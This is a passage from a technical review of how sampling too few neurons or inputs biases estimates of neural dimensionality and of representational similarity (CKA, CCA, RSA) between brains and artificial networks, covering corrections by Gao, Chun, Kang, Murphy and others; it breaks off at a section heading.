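A recording can have the right dimensionality and still distort the distances between patterns. To find out how many neurons keep the distances accurate, Gao and colleagues treat the recorded neurons as random projections of the whole population. They then use the extension of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma to smooth surfaces, with the NTC in place of the surface's volume and curvature:

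m = (K/ε²) (c₁ log NTC + c₂ log N + c₃)

Here ε is the largest fractional error in any distance, and the constants are chosen so that 95 percent of random draws stay within it. Because the size of the whole population, N, appears only in a logarithm, recording a few hundred neurons out of many millions may be enough to estimate the distances well if the assumptions hold.

Their earlier review had a more favourable formula. There, Gao and Ganguli gave the requirement as (K/ε) log NTC, so halving the error would take only twice as many neurons. With ε², it takes four times as many, or equivalently, the error falls as 1/√m. The 2017 version is the one to use. It agrees with the lemma and with the form in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*. (The 2017 discussion still describes the error as falling linearly with the number of neurons, which contradicts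 its own formula.)

To get usable constants, Gao and colleagues simulated random projections of smooth random curves and surfaces. The error grew with log N at first but stopped growing at around N = 10,000, so they dropped N from the formula. The fit that remained was

m = (log₁₀ NTC + 3.5K) / ε²

They used it to plan an experiment that nobody had done yet, in which a monkey reaches to any point on a sphere around its shoulder. This task has three parameters: time and two angles. With the average correlation lengths from the two monkeys, T/τ is 4.41 and each angle contributes 2π/Δ = 3.37, so

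NTC = (2/π)^(3/2) × 4.41 × 3.37 × 3.37 = 25.4

The theory then predicts that the dimensionality will not exceed about 25, no matter how many neurons one records, and that 300 neurons are enough to preserve all distances to within 20 percent. Lahiri and colleagues' formula, which comes from separate simulations, gives 300 to 340 neurons, depending on how one converts the correlation lengths.

The forecast of 300 neurons depends little on the task's complexity (NTC). The term 3.5K contributes 10.5 of the 11.9 in the numerator, and the NTC contributes only 1.4. For example, Gao and colleagues let both angles run through a full circle, although one of them needs only half a circle to cover a sphere. Correcting this halves the NTC but lowers the requirement only from 298 to 290 neurons. At a tolerance of 20 percent, a tenfold increase in the NTC adds 25 neurons, whereas another task parameter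 adds about 88. Tightening the tolerance to 10 percent has a much larger effect, raising the total to about 1,190.

### Do recorded neurons behave like random projections?

This calculation depends on the assumption that activity is randomly oriented relative to the axes of single neurons, so that a sample of neurons is as good as the same number of random projections.

Gao and colleagues tested this on the reaching data. Since they couldn't record a whole motor cortex, they treated the 109 or 42 recorded neurons as the entire network. They took segments of the average activity during a reach in one direction, drew m of the neurons at random, and found the largest error in the distance between the activity at any two moments of the segment. They did this 200 times for each combination of m and segment length and reported the 95th percentile of the errors. They then repeated the analysis with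 m random projections of all the recorded neurons.

The theory predicts that, at a fixed error, m rises linearly with the logarithm of the segment's duration. The mathematics guarantees roughly this behavior for random projections but not for samples of neurons, yet the neurons also fit the prediction well. At errors of 20, 30 and 40 percent, straight lines explained 95 to 98 percent of the variation in m for monkey H and 83 to 93 percent for monkey G. Reaching a given error also took nearly the same number of neurons as projections.

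This is good evidence that the recorded activity was spread over many of the recorded neurons, but weaker evidence about the whole motor cortex. Samples and projections must agree when m equals N, because both then reproduce every distance exactly, and many of the tested samples included a large share of the 109 neurons. For instance, the typical error is about a third smaller when 60 neurons are drawn from 109 than when 60 are drawn from a very large population. The comparison is therefore most informative for small samples.

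The recorded neurons are themselves only a sample of the network. For a single reach, the theory's formula gives a worst-case error of about 19 percent with 109 neurons and 31 percent with 42. The distances that Gao and colleagues treated as the truth could be off by that much even if all their assumptions hold. Any difference between movements that depended on a few neurons the electrodes missed would be absent from both the small samples and the full recording that was treated as the whole network.

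Their error formula, as printed, takes the largest signed error, so it counts distances that come out too long but not those that come out too short. When a sample leaves out the few neurons that carry a difference, the measured distance shrinks, possibly to zero. Anyone who followed the printed formula exactly would therefore miss the most likely failure of unit sampling. This may only be a slip in the notation, since their supplement bounds errors in both directions and Lahiri and colleagues use the absolute value.

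### Sparser activity

Gao and colleagues measured how far the data were from random orientation using *data coherence*, which is the activity of the most active neuron divided by the length of the whole activity pattern, averaged over patterns. It is 1 if only one neuron is active at a time and 1/√m if all m neurons are equally active. Monkey H's data had a coherence of 0.34, compared with 0.27 for randomly oriented activity in the same number of neurons. Squaring these values shows that the most active neuron contributed roughly 12 percent of a pattern's squared length, compared with 7 percent for random orientation. Monkey G's coherence was 0.43, but this isn't directly comparable because coherence tends to be higher in smaller samples.

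To test sparser codes, they simulated recurrent networks, in which neurons feed activity back to one another. They raised the coherence gradually from 0.27 to about 0.5 by changing the connections from a dense random pattern to one in which each neuron mainly drives itself. As coherence rose, the required number of neurons still grew linearly with the logarithm of the duration, but the line became steeper and started higher. The required number of random projections didn't change, as expected. At monkey H's level of coherence, sampling neurons required only slightly more measurements than using random projections.

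Even in the sparsest of these simulations, the most active neuron supplied only about a quarter of a pattern's squared length. Gao and colleagues' conclusion that growth stays logarithmic over "a broad range" of sparsity therefore doesn't extend to a difference carried by a single neuron, which most samples miss completely.

### The neurons that nobody recorded

The forecasts for larger recordings also require the unrecorded neurons to be statistically like the recorded ones, a condition Gao and colleagues call *statistical homogeneity*. If new neurons respond more sharply in time or to a narrower range of directions, τ and Δ shrink, the NTC rises, and the old limit on dimensionality no longer applies.

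They describe several ways the assumption could fail. In some brain areas, neurons with similar functions lie close together, so a wider electrode array would reach neurons with different properties. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that, with such clusters, dimensionality can seem to grow without limit as the recording expands. A task may also involve several brain regions, and the theory would then have to treat each one separately. Even a single region contains several types of cell, which most electrode recordings can't tell apart. One could apply the theory to each type if the types were known, but strongly connected types may not have separate dynamics. Electrodes are also biased towards very active neurons, which is another reason to doubt the assumption.

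Gao and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for motor, premotor, prefrontal and parietal cortex and for the hippocampus, where most neurons respond to a mixture of task variables and neighbouring neurons have no obvious similarity. Trautmann et al. provide some indirect support for motor cortex. Using new recordings from monkeys and data from three earlier studies, they found that combining the activity of all the neurons detected by an electrode, instead of separating them, distorted the estimated population activity only slightly. If neighbouring neurons had systematically opposite preferences, their responses would have cancelled and the distortion should have been larger.

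Gao and colleagues also suggest why the brain might be organized this way. A cortical neuron receives input from perhaps 10,000 others, so it has much the same sampling problem as a neuroscientist. If activity is low-dimensional and widely distributed, the neuron can compute what it needs from this small part of the circuit. The argument is plausible but not decisive, because learning can select which inputs affect a neuron. A neuron that depends on a rare signal can keep the few connections that carry it, while an experimenter inserting an electrode cannot select neurons this way.

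### Single trials

The reaching data were averages of about 145 trials per direction for monkey H and 220 for monkey G. Averaging removes noise, but also anything else that varies from trial to trial, such as attention. So even if a set of neurons gives an accurate average geometry, it may not show what the brain is doing on a particular trial.

Gao and Ganguli worked out a simple case in which P stimuli each produce one noisy response and the underlying patterns lie in a flat, D-dimensional space. An observer can recover this space if m and P are both larger than D and, roughly, if

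SNR × √(mP) > D

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of a single neuron. The total number of neurons again plays no role when it is much larger than the sample. What matters for the noise is the product mP, so an experimenter with fewer neurons can partly make up for it by collecting more responses.

*Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* also reached an encouraging conclusion, using recordings from monkey visual cortex without averaging away the variation between trials. Tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant patterns of variability that neurons share. The recordings contained only 80 neurons, so the study used simulated spiking networks to extend the result to larger populations. Networks with clustered connections matched the recordings better than those without clusters, and the two kinds scaled differently as the number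 of neurons grew. The result for larger populations therefore depended on how the neurons were connected, which the recordings did not measure directly.

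## Does measured dimensionality settle as more units are observed?

Gao and colleagues predicted that recording more neurons in monkey motor cortex would never raise the dimensionality of activity during reaching above about 10. In some larger recordings since then, from other animals, dimensionality levels off within a few thousand neurons, but one group found it still rising at a million in mouse cortex. Part of the disagreement is statistical. A small sample gives too low a participation ratio even if it is perfectly representative of the network, so the measured value rises at first in any network.

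### How small samples bias the participation ratio

Suppose the whole network has a participation ratio of D over all possible inputs, and an observer records m units while presenting P inputs. Chun and colleagues showed that, on average and approximately,

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/m + 1/D

A true value of 50 is therefore measured as about 29 with 200 inputs and 100 units. If the number of inputs stays at 200, the measurement levels off at 40 as the observer adds units, because the 1/P term remains. The common safeguard of plotting measured dimensionality against the number of units and looking for a plateau therefore doesn't, on its own, show that the measurement has reached the true value.

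The extra terms come from the Gram matrix. If every pattern has length 1, the participation ratio is one divided by the average squared inner product between patterns. For two different inputs drawn at random, that average is 1/D. But a sample's Gram matrix also has P entries, a fraction 1/P of the total, that pair an input with itself. These all equal 1, so they raise the average by about 1/P. Sampling units adds about 1/m in the same way, because squaring an inner product multiplies each unit's contribution by that of every unit, including its own.

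This formula assumes that all patterns are equally long, that all units vary equally, and that P, m and D are large. For units that vary unequally, Chun and colleagues replace m with mψ, where ψ is the effective fraction of units with large responses. If ψ is 0.1, then 100 units count as 10, and the measured dimensionality in the example drops from 29 to 8. Sparse activity, such as Hromádka and colleagues found in rats, therefore increases the bias.

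### Removing the bias

Chun and colleagues correct for the bias by leaving out the terms that cause it. The numerator and denominator of the participation ratio are both averages of products of activations, and the corrected version uses only products that combine different inputs and different units. Because different inputs and units are drawn independently, these products have the right expected value, so the numerator and denominator are correct on average. Their ratio still has a small bias, which is noticeable only when P or m is very small.

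The correction doesn't require knowing how the activity is distributed, but it assumes that both inputs and units are sampled at random. If an electrode favours some kinds of neuron and the experimenter knows by how much, weights can compensate, but not for a kind of neuron that never appears in the sample. The correction is also right only on average over all the samples an observer could have drawn. An observer who has only units 1 to 5 of the six-unit example can't use any formula to discover that unit 6 adds a second dimension.

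Noise causes a separate error because random fluctuations in each unit add dimensions. Chun and colleagues handle this by presenting every input twice and multiplying activations from the first presentation by those from the second. This averages out noise that is independent between presentations, but not slow drift that affects both.

In a simulation with a true dimensionality of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of P and m, while the usual estimate was far too low. Chun and colleagues then drew subsets from four sets of responses to natural images: calcium imaging of mouse visual cortex, electrode recordings from two visual areas in macaques, and fMRI of human visual cortex. The corrected estimate hardly changed with the number of inputs or units in the subset. Nobody knows the true dimensionality of these brain areas, so Chun and colleagues could only compare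 each subset with the full recording. An unbiased estimator should pass this test even if the unrecorded neurons differ considerably from the recorded ones.

Studies of artificial networks are usually short of inputs rather than units. Chun and colleagues measured the layers of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They read all 4,096 units in a layer, so correcting for the number of units made almost no difference, but correcting for the number of sentences made a large difference. With only a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate still showed dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and falling again, but it hid finer differences between layers. This follows from the formula, which for 48 sentences gives an estimate of 32 for a layer with a true dimensionality of 100 and 38 for a layer with 200.

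### Short recordings

Many experiments record spontaneous activity or a continuous movement, so the rows of the activation matrix are moments in time instead of separate inputs. Successive moments are nearly identical, and a thousand of them may be worth only ten independent ones. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, derived the consequences for a network with random connections. For recordings of duration T much longer than the correlation time τ, their result amounts to

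1/measured ≈ τ/T + 1/D

This is the formula for sampled inputs with T/τ in place of P. (If correlations fall off as a bell curve, T/τ is also the neural task complexity of a task whose only parameter is time.)

A reach lasts about a second, and cortical activity typically stays correlated for about 100 milliseconds, so T/τ is around 10. A network with D = 100 would then have a measured dimensionality of 9.1, and one with D = 1,000 would have 9.9. Zhao and colleagues compared a random network of 800 neurons with recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions. In time windows longer than τ, the random network's dimensionality was as low as that of the recordings. In shorter windows the two differed, which Zhao and colleagues expected because they had not modelled the details of single neurons.

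This agreement is weak evidence that motor cortex is randomly connected. At the longer durations in the data, the model's possible predictions differed by at most about three dimensions and were close to the prediction for neurons that don't interact. The theory is also least reliable for strong external inputs, near the point where the network's activity stops fluctuating. But the result does undermine the common inference that low dimensionality implies specially organised wiring. Measuring the long-run dimensionality of 800 neurons would require far more than 80 seconds of activity under constant conditions. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting τ and the dimensionality for several window lengths, so that others can tell how much of a low value is due to the duration.

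### Growth that levels off

Once a recording is complete, an exact formula gives the effect of using only m of its units. Let σ² be the variance of a unit, C the covariance of two different units, and E an average over units or pairs of units. Then, for a typical random subset,

1/measured ≈ (1/m) × E(σ⁴)/E(σ²)² + (1 − 1/m) × E(C²)/E(σ²)²

As m grows, the first term disappears, and the participation ratio approaches

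limit = E(σ²)² / E(C²)

Wang and colleagues use this limit to explain why dimensionality levels off. Even weak correlations can cause this. If all units have the same variance and the typical correlation between two of them is 0.1 in magnitude, the limit is 100. If the typical correlation is 0.05, the limit is 400.

When m is well below the limit, the participation ratio grows in proportion to m. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that dimensionality increased linearly with the number of neurons in small groups from the sensory cortex of alert rats, and that it increased faster between stimuli than during them. But linear growth in a small sample is little evidence of how dimensionality will grow in a larger one. With a limit of 300 and equal variances, 10 units give a participation ratio of 9.7 and 100 units give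 75, but 1,000 units give only 231 and 10,000 give 291.

Larval zebrafish are useful for studying larger samples because their brains are small and transparent enough to image whole. Wang and colleagues imaged the brains of six fish ten times per second for about 15 minutes each. Five of the fish were hunting a paramecium, a single-celled organism. They divided each brain into about 2,000 regions, each probably containing several neighbouring neurons. When they sampled regions at random, dimensionality rose with the number of regions and then levelled off at the predicted limit.

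The match between curve and prediction is not a strong test, because the prediction is derived algebraically from the same data. The more informative result is that the average squared covariance across a whole brain was large enough for dimensionality to level off within the recording. However, this average includes sampling error. Two independent units, each with variance σ² and measured at P independent moments, have an average squared covariance of σ⁴/P, so even a population of independent units would appear to level off at P dimensions. Wang and colleagues found similar patterns in other fish and mouse recordings, some with tens of thousands of neurons, but most of their analyses used only 1,024 neurons from each.

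They also found that the shape of the eigenvalue spectrum barely depended on the number of regions. When they plotted the eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, against rank divided by the number of regions, the curves for the full set, half of it, a quarter and so on nearly coincided. This *scale invariance* disappeared when they kept the eigenvalues but replaced the eigenvectors with random ones. Gao and Ganguli's model of recording as random projection assumes that the eigenvectors are random relative to the units, so the zebrafish data are evidence against that assumption, at least for the shape of the spectrum.

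In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026) analysed 26 sessions from mice, with 125 to 520 visual cortex neurons in each. The mice were free to run on a treadmill in front of a blank grey screen. Their neural activity switched abruptly among 5 to 11 states per session. Neurons that change together when the state changes add covariance, which lowers measured dimensionality, so Dahmen and colleagues measured it within each state. Within a state, the average covariance was small, and the spread of many weak positive and negative covariances around that average limited dimensionality.

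When Dahmen and colleagues then put larger values of m into the formula, the participation ratio levelled off by a few thousand neurons, at a value in the hundreds. To check such extrapolations, they imaged up to about 10,000 neurons in mouse frontal cortex and predicted that sample's dimensionality from 275 neurons. On average, the true value lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, and this standard deviation was typically 28 percent of the true value. A few hundred neurons can therefore give a rough estimate of the dimensionality of thousands in the same area. The check doesn't cover neurons elsewhere, which may have different covariances.

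Their simulations show why the early part of the curve is a poor guide to whether dimensionality will level off. They built two networks with the same average covariance and the same variation in activity between neurons, but one had strong connections and the other weak. Dimensionality grew similarly in small samples of both, but in larger samples it levelled off in the strongly connected network and kept rising in the other. Strong connections let activity spread along long chains of neurons, which produces a wide range of covariances.

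The limit still depends on the size of the network. In the theory that Dahmen and colleagues use, the participation ratio of a whole network of N neurons is

D = N(1 − R²)²

where R measures the strength of the recurrent connections and is below 1 in a stable network. With R = 0.9, D is 3.6 percent of N. Sampling more neurons from one such network eventually adds almost nothing, but a network twice as large with the same R has twice the dimensionality.

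### Random, anatomical and functional samples

These results all assume random sampling, which keeps the average squared covariance the same for small and large samples. Imaging every neuron in one brain region gives an *anatomical* sample instead, and selecting units with similar activity gives a *functional* sample. Such similar units have large covariances, so a functional sample has a lower dimensionality than a random sample of the same size. As a functional sample expands to include less similar units, the average squared covariance falls and the dimensionality continues to grow.

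To calculate this effect, Wang and colleagues place each unit at a point in an abstract functional space with d dimensions. The correlation between two units falls off with their distance as a power law with exponent μ. Random sampling thins out the points everywhere, whereas functional sampling keeps a dense cluster. For large samples that contain a fraction k of the units, the dimensionality relative to random sampling is

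(1 − r² + k²r²)^(μ/d)

where r is the correlation between where units are in the brain and where they are in functional space. If r is 0, neighbours in the brain are no more alike than other units, and an anatomical sample is as good as a random one. If r is 1, anatomical and functional sampling coincide, and the expression becomes k^(2μ/d).

In the fish, r was at most about 0.34 on average. At that r, with μ = 0.5 and d = 2, as in Wang and colleagues' simulations, an anatomical sample of one-eighth of the units would have 97 percent of the dimensionality of a random sample, and a purely functional sample would have 35 percent. In the recordings, the dimensionality of anatomical samples also fell between the other two, closer to that of random samples.

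The fish results may not hold in every brain area. Where neurons with similar preferences lie close together, r is higher and dimensionality levels off later, if at all. In an artificial network, selecting units because they respond to similar inputs also produces a functional sample, which will tend to underestimate the layer's dimensionality.

### Why a million neurons can still add dimensions

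The largest recording appears to contradict this. In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (2024), Manley, Demas and colleagues imaged up to a million neurons across mouse cortex almost simultaneously and found that dimensionality kept growing with the number of neurons. Half the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animal's behaviour. The many other dimensions had no immediate connection to behaviour, and their activity patterns were fine-grained but spread across the cortex.

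However, Manley and colleagues used shared variance component analysis, not the participation ratio. Their method splits the neurons into two groups and finds patterns in one that vary together with patterns in the other. It then tests whether the relationship holds at time points not used to find it. Every pattern that passes counts as one dimension, however little variance it explains. The participation ratio weights dimensions by their variance, so thousands of low-variance dimensions may hardly affect it.

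For example, suppose that the first eigenvalue is 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on.

| Number of dimensions | Participation ratio | Components needed for half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 58 | 75 |
| 100,000 | 89 | 237 |
| 1,000,000 | 126 | 749 |

The count grows a thousandfold, while the participation ratio grows less than fourfold. The activity that Manley and colleagues recorded is more concentrated than this, with 16 components accounting for half its variance. If 16 eigenvalues add up to half the total, the sum of their squares is at least (1/2)²/16, or 1/64, of the squared total, so the participation ratio can't exceed 64, even if the number of reliable dimensions keeps growing.

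Wang and colleagues also attribute the disagreement with their own results to the method, noting that estimates based on principal components often level off. Dahmen and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not hold for measures that count dimensions without weighting them. A pattern that extends weakly across the cortex may be indistinguishable from noise in a thousand neurons and become detectable in a million, so the growing count doesn't imply that new dimensions exist only in larger populations.

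The 1/i spectrum in the table is close to one measured in mouse visual cortex. In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues published the recordings of about 10,000 neurons there that Ganguli's talk had prompted. They averaged responses over repetitions of each image and found, as Wang and colleagues describe, that the eigenvalues fell off as a power of rank with an exponent of about 1 or slightly more. Stringer and colleagues argued that this rate balances an efficient code against a smooth one, in which similar images evoke similar activity.

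An exponent of 1 is also the boundary between unbounded and bounded growth of the participation ratio. Above 1, the ratio has a finite limit but may approach it extremely slowly. With an exponent of 1.04, the ratio is about 80 for a million dimensions, while its limit is about 415. A graph of such data could look flat long before dimensionality had settled.

In the zebrafish, the large eigenvalues fell off much more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.47. If all eigenvalues fell off with that exponent, the participation ratio would grow almost in proportion to the number of units. But Wang and colleagues fitted the exponent only to the top 10 percent of eigenvalues and left out the four largest, which have the greatest effect on the participation ratio. They also stress that levelling off and scale invariance have different causes, so a network can have one without the other.

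### Information in the small dimensions

Dimensions with little variance can matter a great deal to a decoder, even if they hardly affect the participation ratio. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) studied this using recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice. The mice saw striped patterns tilted between 43 and 47 degrees, about a thousand times per degree. Moosavi and colleagues calculated how well a linear decoder could distinguish tilts above 45 degrees from the others with different numbers of neurons.

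They measured *linear Fisher information*, which determines how precisely the best linear decoder can detect a small change in the stimulus. It is a sum over the principal components of the noise, the variation between repeated responses to the same stimulus:

information = Σ sᵢ² / λᵢ

Here sᵢ is how far the average response moves along component i when the stimulus changes, and λᵢ is the noise variance along that component. A component with little signal can still contribute a lot if its noise is even smaller.

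The total signal, Σ sᵢ², grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but so do the largest noise variances. If nearly all the signal lay along the noisiest components, information would eventually stop growing as neurons were added. Moosavi and colleagues found that noisier components did carry more of the signal, with each component's share proportional to λ^γ. In one mouse, γ was about 1.42, below the critical value of 1.86 above which information would stop growing. Information therefore grew roughly as m^0.52, so doubling the number of neurons increased it by about 43 percent. Estimates for the other four mice were also below their critical values, even after a correction for the limited number of trials.

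The participation ratio behaves differently in the same data. In that mouse, the largest noise eigenvalues fell off with an exponent of about 1.16. If this decay continued in an infinitely large population, the participation ratio of the noise would level off at roughly 30 while the information kept growing. Analyses that keep only the leading components can miss this growth. When Moosavi and colleagues applied such a method to simulated activity whose information had no upper limit, the estimated information still levelled off. An earlier study had used the same method to conclude that information in visual cortex saturates.

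The claim of unlimited growth is an extrapolation. Moosavi and colleagues estimated γ from groups of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons in mice passively watching one narrow range of tilts. The growth must also stop, because the cortex has a finite number of neurons and can't contain more information about the stimulus than the retina supplies.

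## How much does a partial sample distort a comparison between two networks?

Dimensionality describes a single network, but neuroscientists also want to know how alike two networks are, for example when they compare the same brain area in two monkeys or rank image-recognition models by how closely their activity resembles a brain recording. Recording few units makes two networks look less alike than they are, while presenting few inputs makes them look more alike.

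### Three similarity scores

Three common scores can be computed from the centred Gram matrices of two networks that process the same P inputs. Each eigenvalue of such a matrix is proportional to the variance along one principal component. The matching eigenvector has one number per input, showing how far that input lies along the component. Let λᵢ and uᵢ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of one network, and μⱼ and wⱼ those of the other. The squared overlap Mᵢⱼ = (uᵢ·wⱼ)² is 1 if the two eigenvectors are identical up to sign and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

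*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing artificial networks, weights each overlap by the two components' variances:

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ Mᵢⱼ / √(Σλᵢ² × Σμⱼ²)

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average squared correlation is

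CCA = Σ Mᵢⱼ / min(D₁, D₂)

where D₁ and D₂ count the components with nonzero variance, and the sum covers only those. A component with tiny variance therefore counts as much as the largest one. If both networks have more units than there are inputs, CCA is generally 1, however different the networks are. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score has this problem if it doesn't change when the activity undergoes an invertible linear transformation. With 1,000 inputs and only 500 units in each network, two unrelated networks still have a CCA of about 0.5. A common remedy is to keep only the leading components, for instance the top ten.

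*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists:

RSA = corr(d₁, d₂)

The squared distance between inputs a and b is Σ λᵢ(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b))², so RSA also depends only on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Alex Williams showed in 2024 that RSA with an extra centring step is equivalent to CKA.

Suppose two networks are exact copies of the six-unit example from the first section, and an observer sees all six units of one but only five of the other.

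| Missing unit | CKA | CCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Unit 6 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.68 |

All three scores would be 1 if the observer saw every unit. CCA stays at 1 even without unit 6, because the one remaining component has a perfect match in the complete network.

### Why few units make networks look less alike

A random sample of units estimates the Gram matrix correctly on average, after rescaling, but the eigenvectors are more fragile. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, calculated how far they drift from those of the whole network, treating the recorded neurons as random projections. Their theory gives a matrix Q of expected squared overlaps between the sample's eigenvectors and the true ones. With very many measurements, each sample eigenvector matches its true counterpart. With few, it becomes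 a mixture of many true eigenvectors. If the other network is completely observed, the measured overlaps are on average

measured M = Q × true M

The simplest case is a network with one eigenvalue of 1 + θ and all others equal to 1. Let q = P/m, the number of inputs divided by the number of sampled units. In large samples, the direction with the larger eigenvalue is visible only if θ exceeds √q, a threshold called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. Above it, random matrix theory gives the squared overlap between the sample's leading eigenvector and the true one as

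(1 − q/θ²) / (1 + q/θ)

The sample's leading eigenvector is almost unrelated to the true one when the number of observed units is below a threshold. For 1,000 inputs and θ = 1.5, that threshold is 444 units.

| Sampled units | q | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 | about 0 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The threshold exists because sampling spreads out eigenvalues that are equal in the whole network. Nearly all the true eigenvalues are 1, but with 250 units the nonzero sample eigenvalues range from about 1 to 9, so a direction with a true eigenvalue of 2.5 can't be distinguished from the rest. With 2,000 units, the others range only from 0.09 to 2.9, and that direction's sample eigenvalue is above them, at about 3.3.

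More inputs can also help. If the direction reflects a consistent difference among the inputs, doubling the number of inputs doubles θ but raises √q by only 41 percent. The threshold then depends on the number of units multiplied by the number of inputs, as in Gao and Ganguli's condition for noisy single trials.

Kang and colleagues checked their theory on ResNet18, an image-recognition network, using small photographs from CIFAR-10. The predicted overlaps matched the measured ones for the first few eigenvectors. With fewer measurements, fewer eigenvectors remained reliable, and the layer's CKA with its own sample dropped. However, they generated these samples by random projection instead of picking units, so the test confirms their calculation but not the assumption that sampled units behave like projections.

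Sampling can even reverse the ranking of two models. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain and two models, one sharing the brain's first three components and the other sharing the next three. The second model had the higher CCA over the top ten components when all of the brain's units were included. But sampling distorts smaller components more, so the first model scored higher with 30 sampled units and 200 inputs.

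### Estimating the similarity of the whole networks

Kang and colleagues also work backwards from a sample to the similarity that a complete recording would show. Their algorithm compares a sampled brain with a model whose units are all known:

1. Assume that the whole brain area's eigenvalues fall off with rank i as i^(−1−δ), and find the δ that best explains the sample's eigenvalues.
2. Calculate Q from δ, the number of inputs and the number of sampled units. This doesn't require the true eigenvectors, since Q depends only on the eigenvalues.
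3. Measure the squared overlaps between the sample's eigenvectors and the model's.
4. Search for a matrix of true overlaps, with all entries between 0 and 1, that comes closest to the measured overlaps when multiplied by Q. Simply inverting Q fails unless there are many more units than inputs.
5. Use the estimated overlaps and eigenvalues to calculate CKA or CCA.

In simulations with two identical networks, the algorithm estimated a similarity close to 1 from about 20 units, while the uncorrected scores were much lower. Kang and colleagues then applied it to a recording of 103 neurons in V2, an early visual area of the monkey brain. They reduced the recording to 20 neurons and compared it with 32 image-recognition models. The estimates were consistently higher than the uncorrected scores, as they should be after a correction, but nobody knows the true similarity, so the test doesn't show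 that the estimates are accurate.

The algorithm recovers only the leading components, because the smaller ones mix too thoroughly. This matters little for CKA, which gives small components little weight. The assumed spectrum is a bigger concern, since the zebrafish eigenvalues in the previous section, for example, did not follow a single power law. The overlaps also vary from one sample to the next, even with many inputs, and an experimenter usually has only one sample.

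The random-projection assumption also rules out concentrated features. When unit 6 is missing from the six-unit example, the sample loses a whole component, but the remaining eigenvector matches the true one perfectly, so there is no drift to correct.

### Why few inputs make networks look more alike

If there are far more units than inputs, even random numbers can have a CKA near 1. For two unrelated matrices of random numbers with P rows and m₁ and m₂ columns, the expected value is approximately

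CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + P/m₁)(1 + P/m₂))

With 1,000 units in each network, this gives 0.09 for 10,000 inputs, 0.5 for 1,000 inputs and 0.91 for 100 inputs. Random patterns over many units are nearly orthogonal and have nearly equal lengths. Both Gram matrices therefore have large, similar numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, so they look alike.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how much this affects comparisons between brains and models. They compared two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with fMRI responses to 720 images and recordings of the brain's magnetic fields (MEG) for 1,854 images. Each dataset came from three people. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses to break their match with the images. Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA only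 slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG, so nearly all of the apparent similarity was unrelated to the images.

A *debiased* CKA, which leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centring, was about zero for shuffled and random data. With the correct order, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still about zero for MEG. It also recovered a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

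Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general structure that brain recordings share, whatever the images. Dimensionality could account for much of this. The average of ordinary CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly

√(PR₁ × PR₂) / (P − 1)

where PR₁ and PR₂ are the measured participation ratios. Suppose that a layer has a participation ratio of 50 for 720 images. Its average CKA with shuffled recordings would be 0.04 if those had a participation ratio of 20. Random numbers for 1,000 voxels have a participation ratio of about 419, which would raise the average to 0.20. Random data can therefore score higher than shuffled brain data without resembling the layer any more closely.

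The bias also affects comparisons between AI models, even though researchers can read all of their units. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks become more alike as they grow, even if some process images and others text. But larger models tend to have wider layers, which raise the CKA expected by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the chance component of this maximum grows at most as the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Going from 12 to 48 layers in both models increases the number of pairs from 144 to 2,304 and raises that limit by about 25 percent.

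Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling the inputs of one network many times and recalculating the score each time. Scores typical of shuffled data become zero, and higher ones are rescaled so that the maximum stays at 1. If the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, they repeat the whole search for each shuffle. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for CKA and other scores that use all pairs of inputs. Image and text models still agreed significantly about which inputs are one another's nearest neighbours, though not about how far apart those neighbours are. Scores based on nearest neighbours include little chance agreement even before correction. For two unrelated networks of any width, the expected share of common neighbours is k/(P − 1) for k neighbours among P inputs, or about 1 percent for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

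### Correcting for missing units as well

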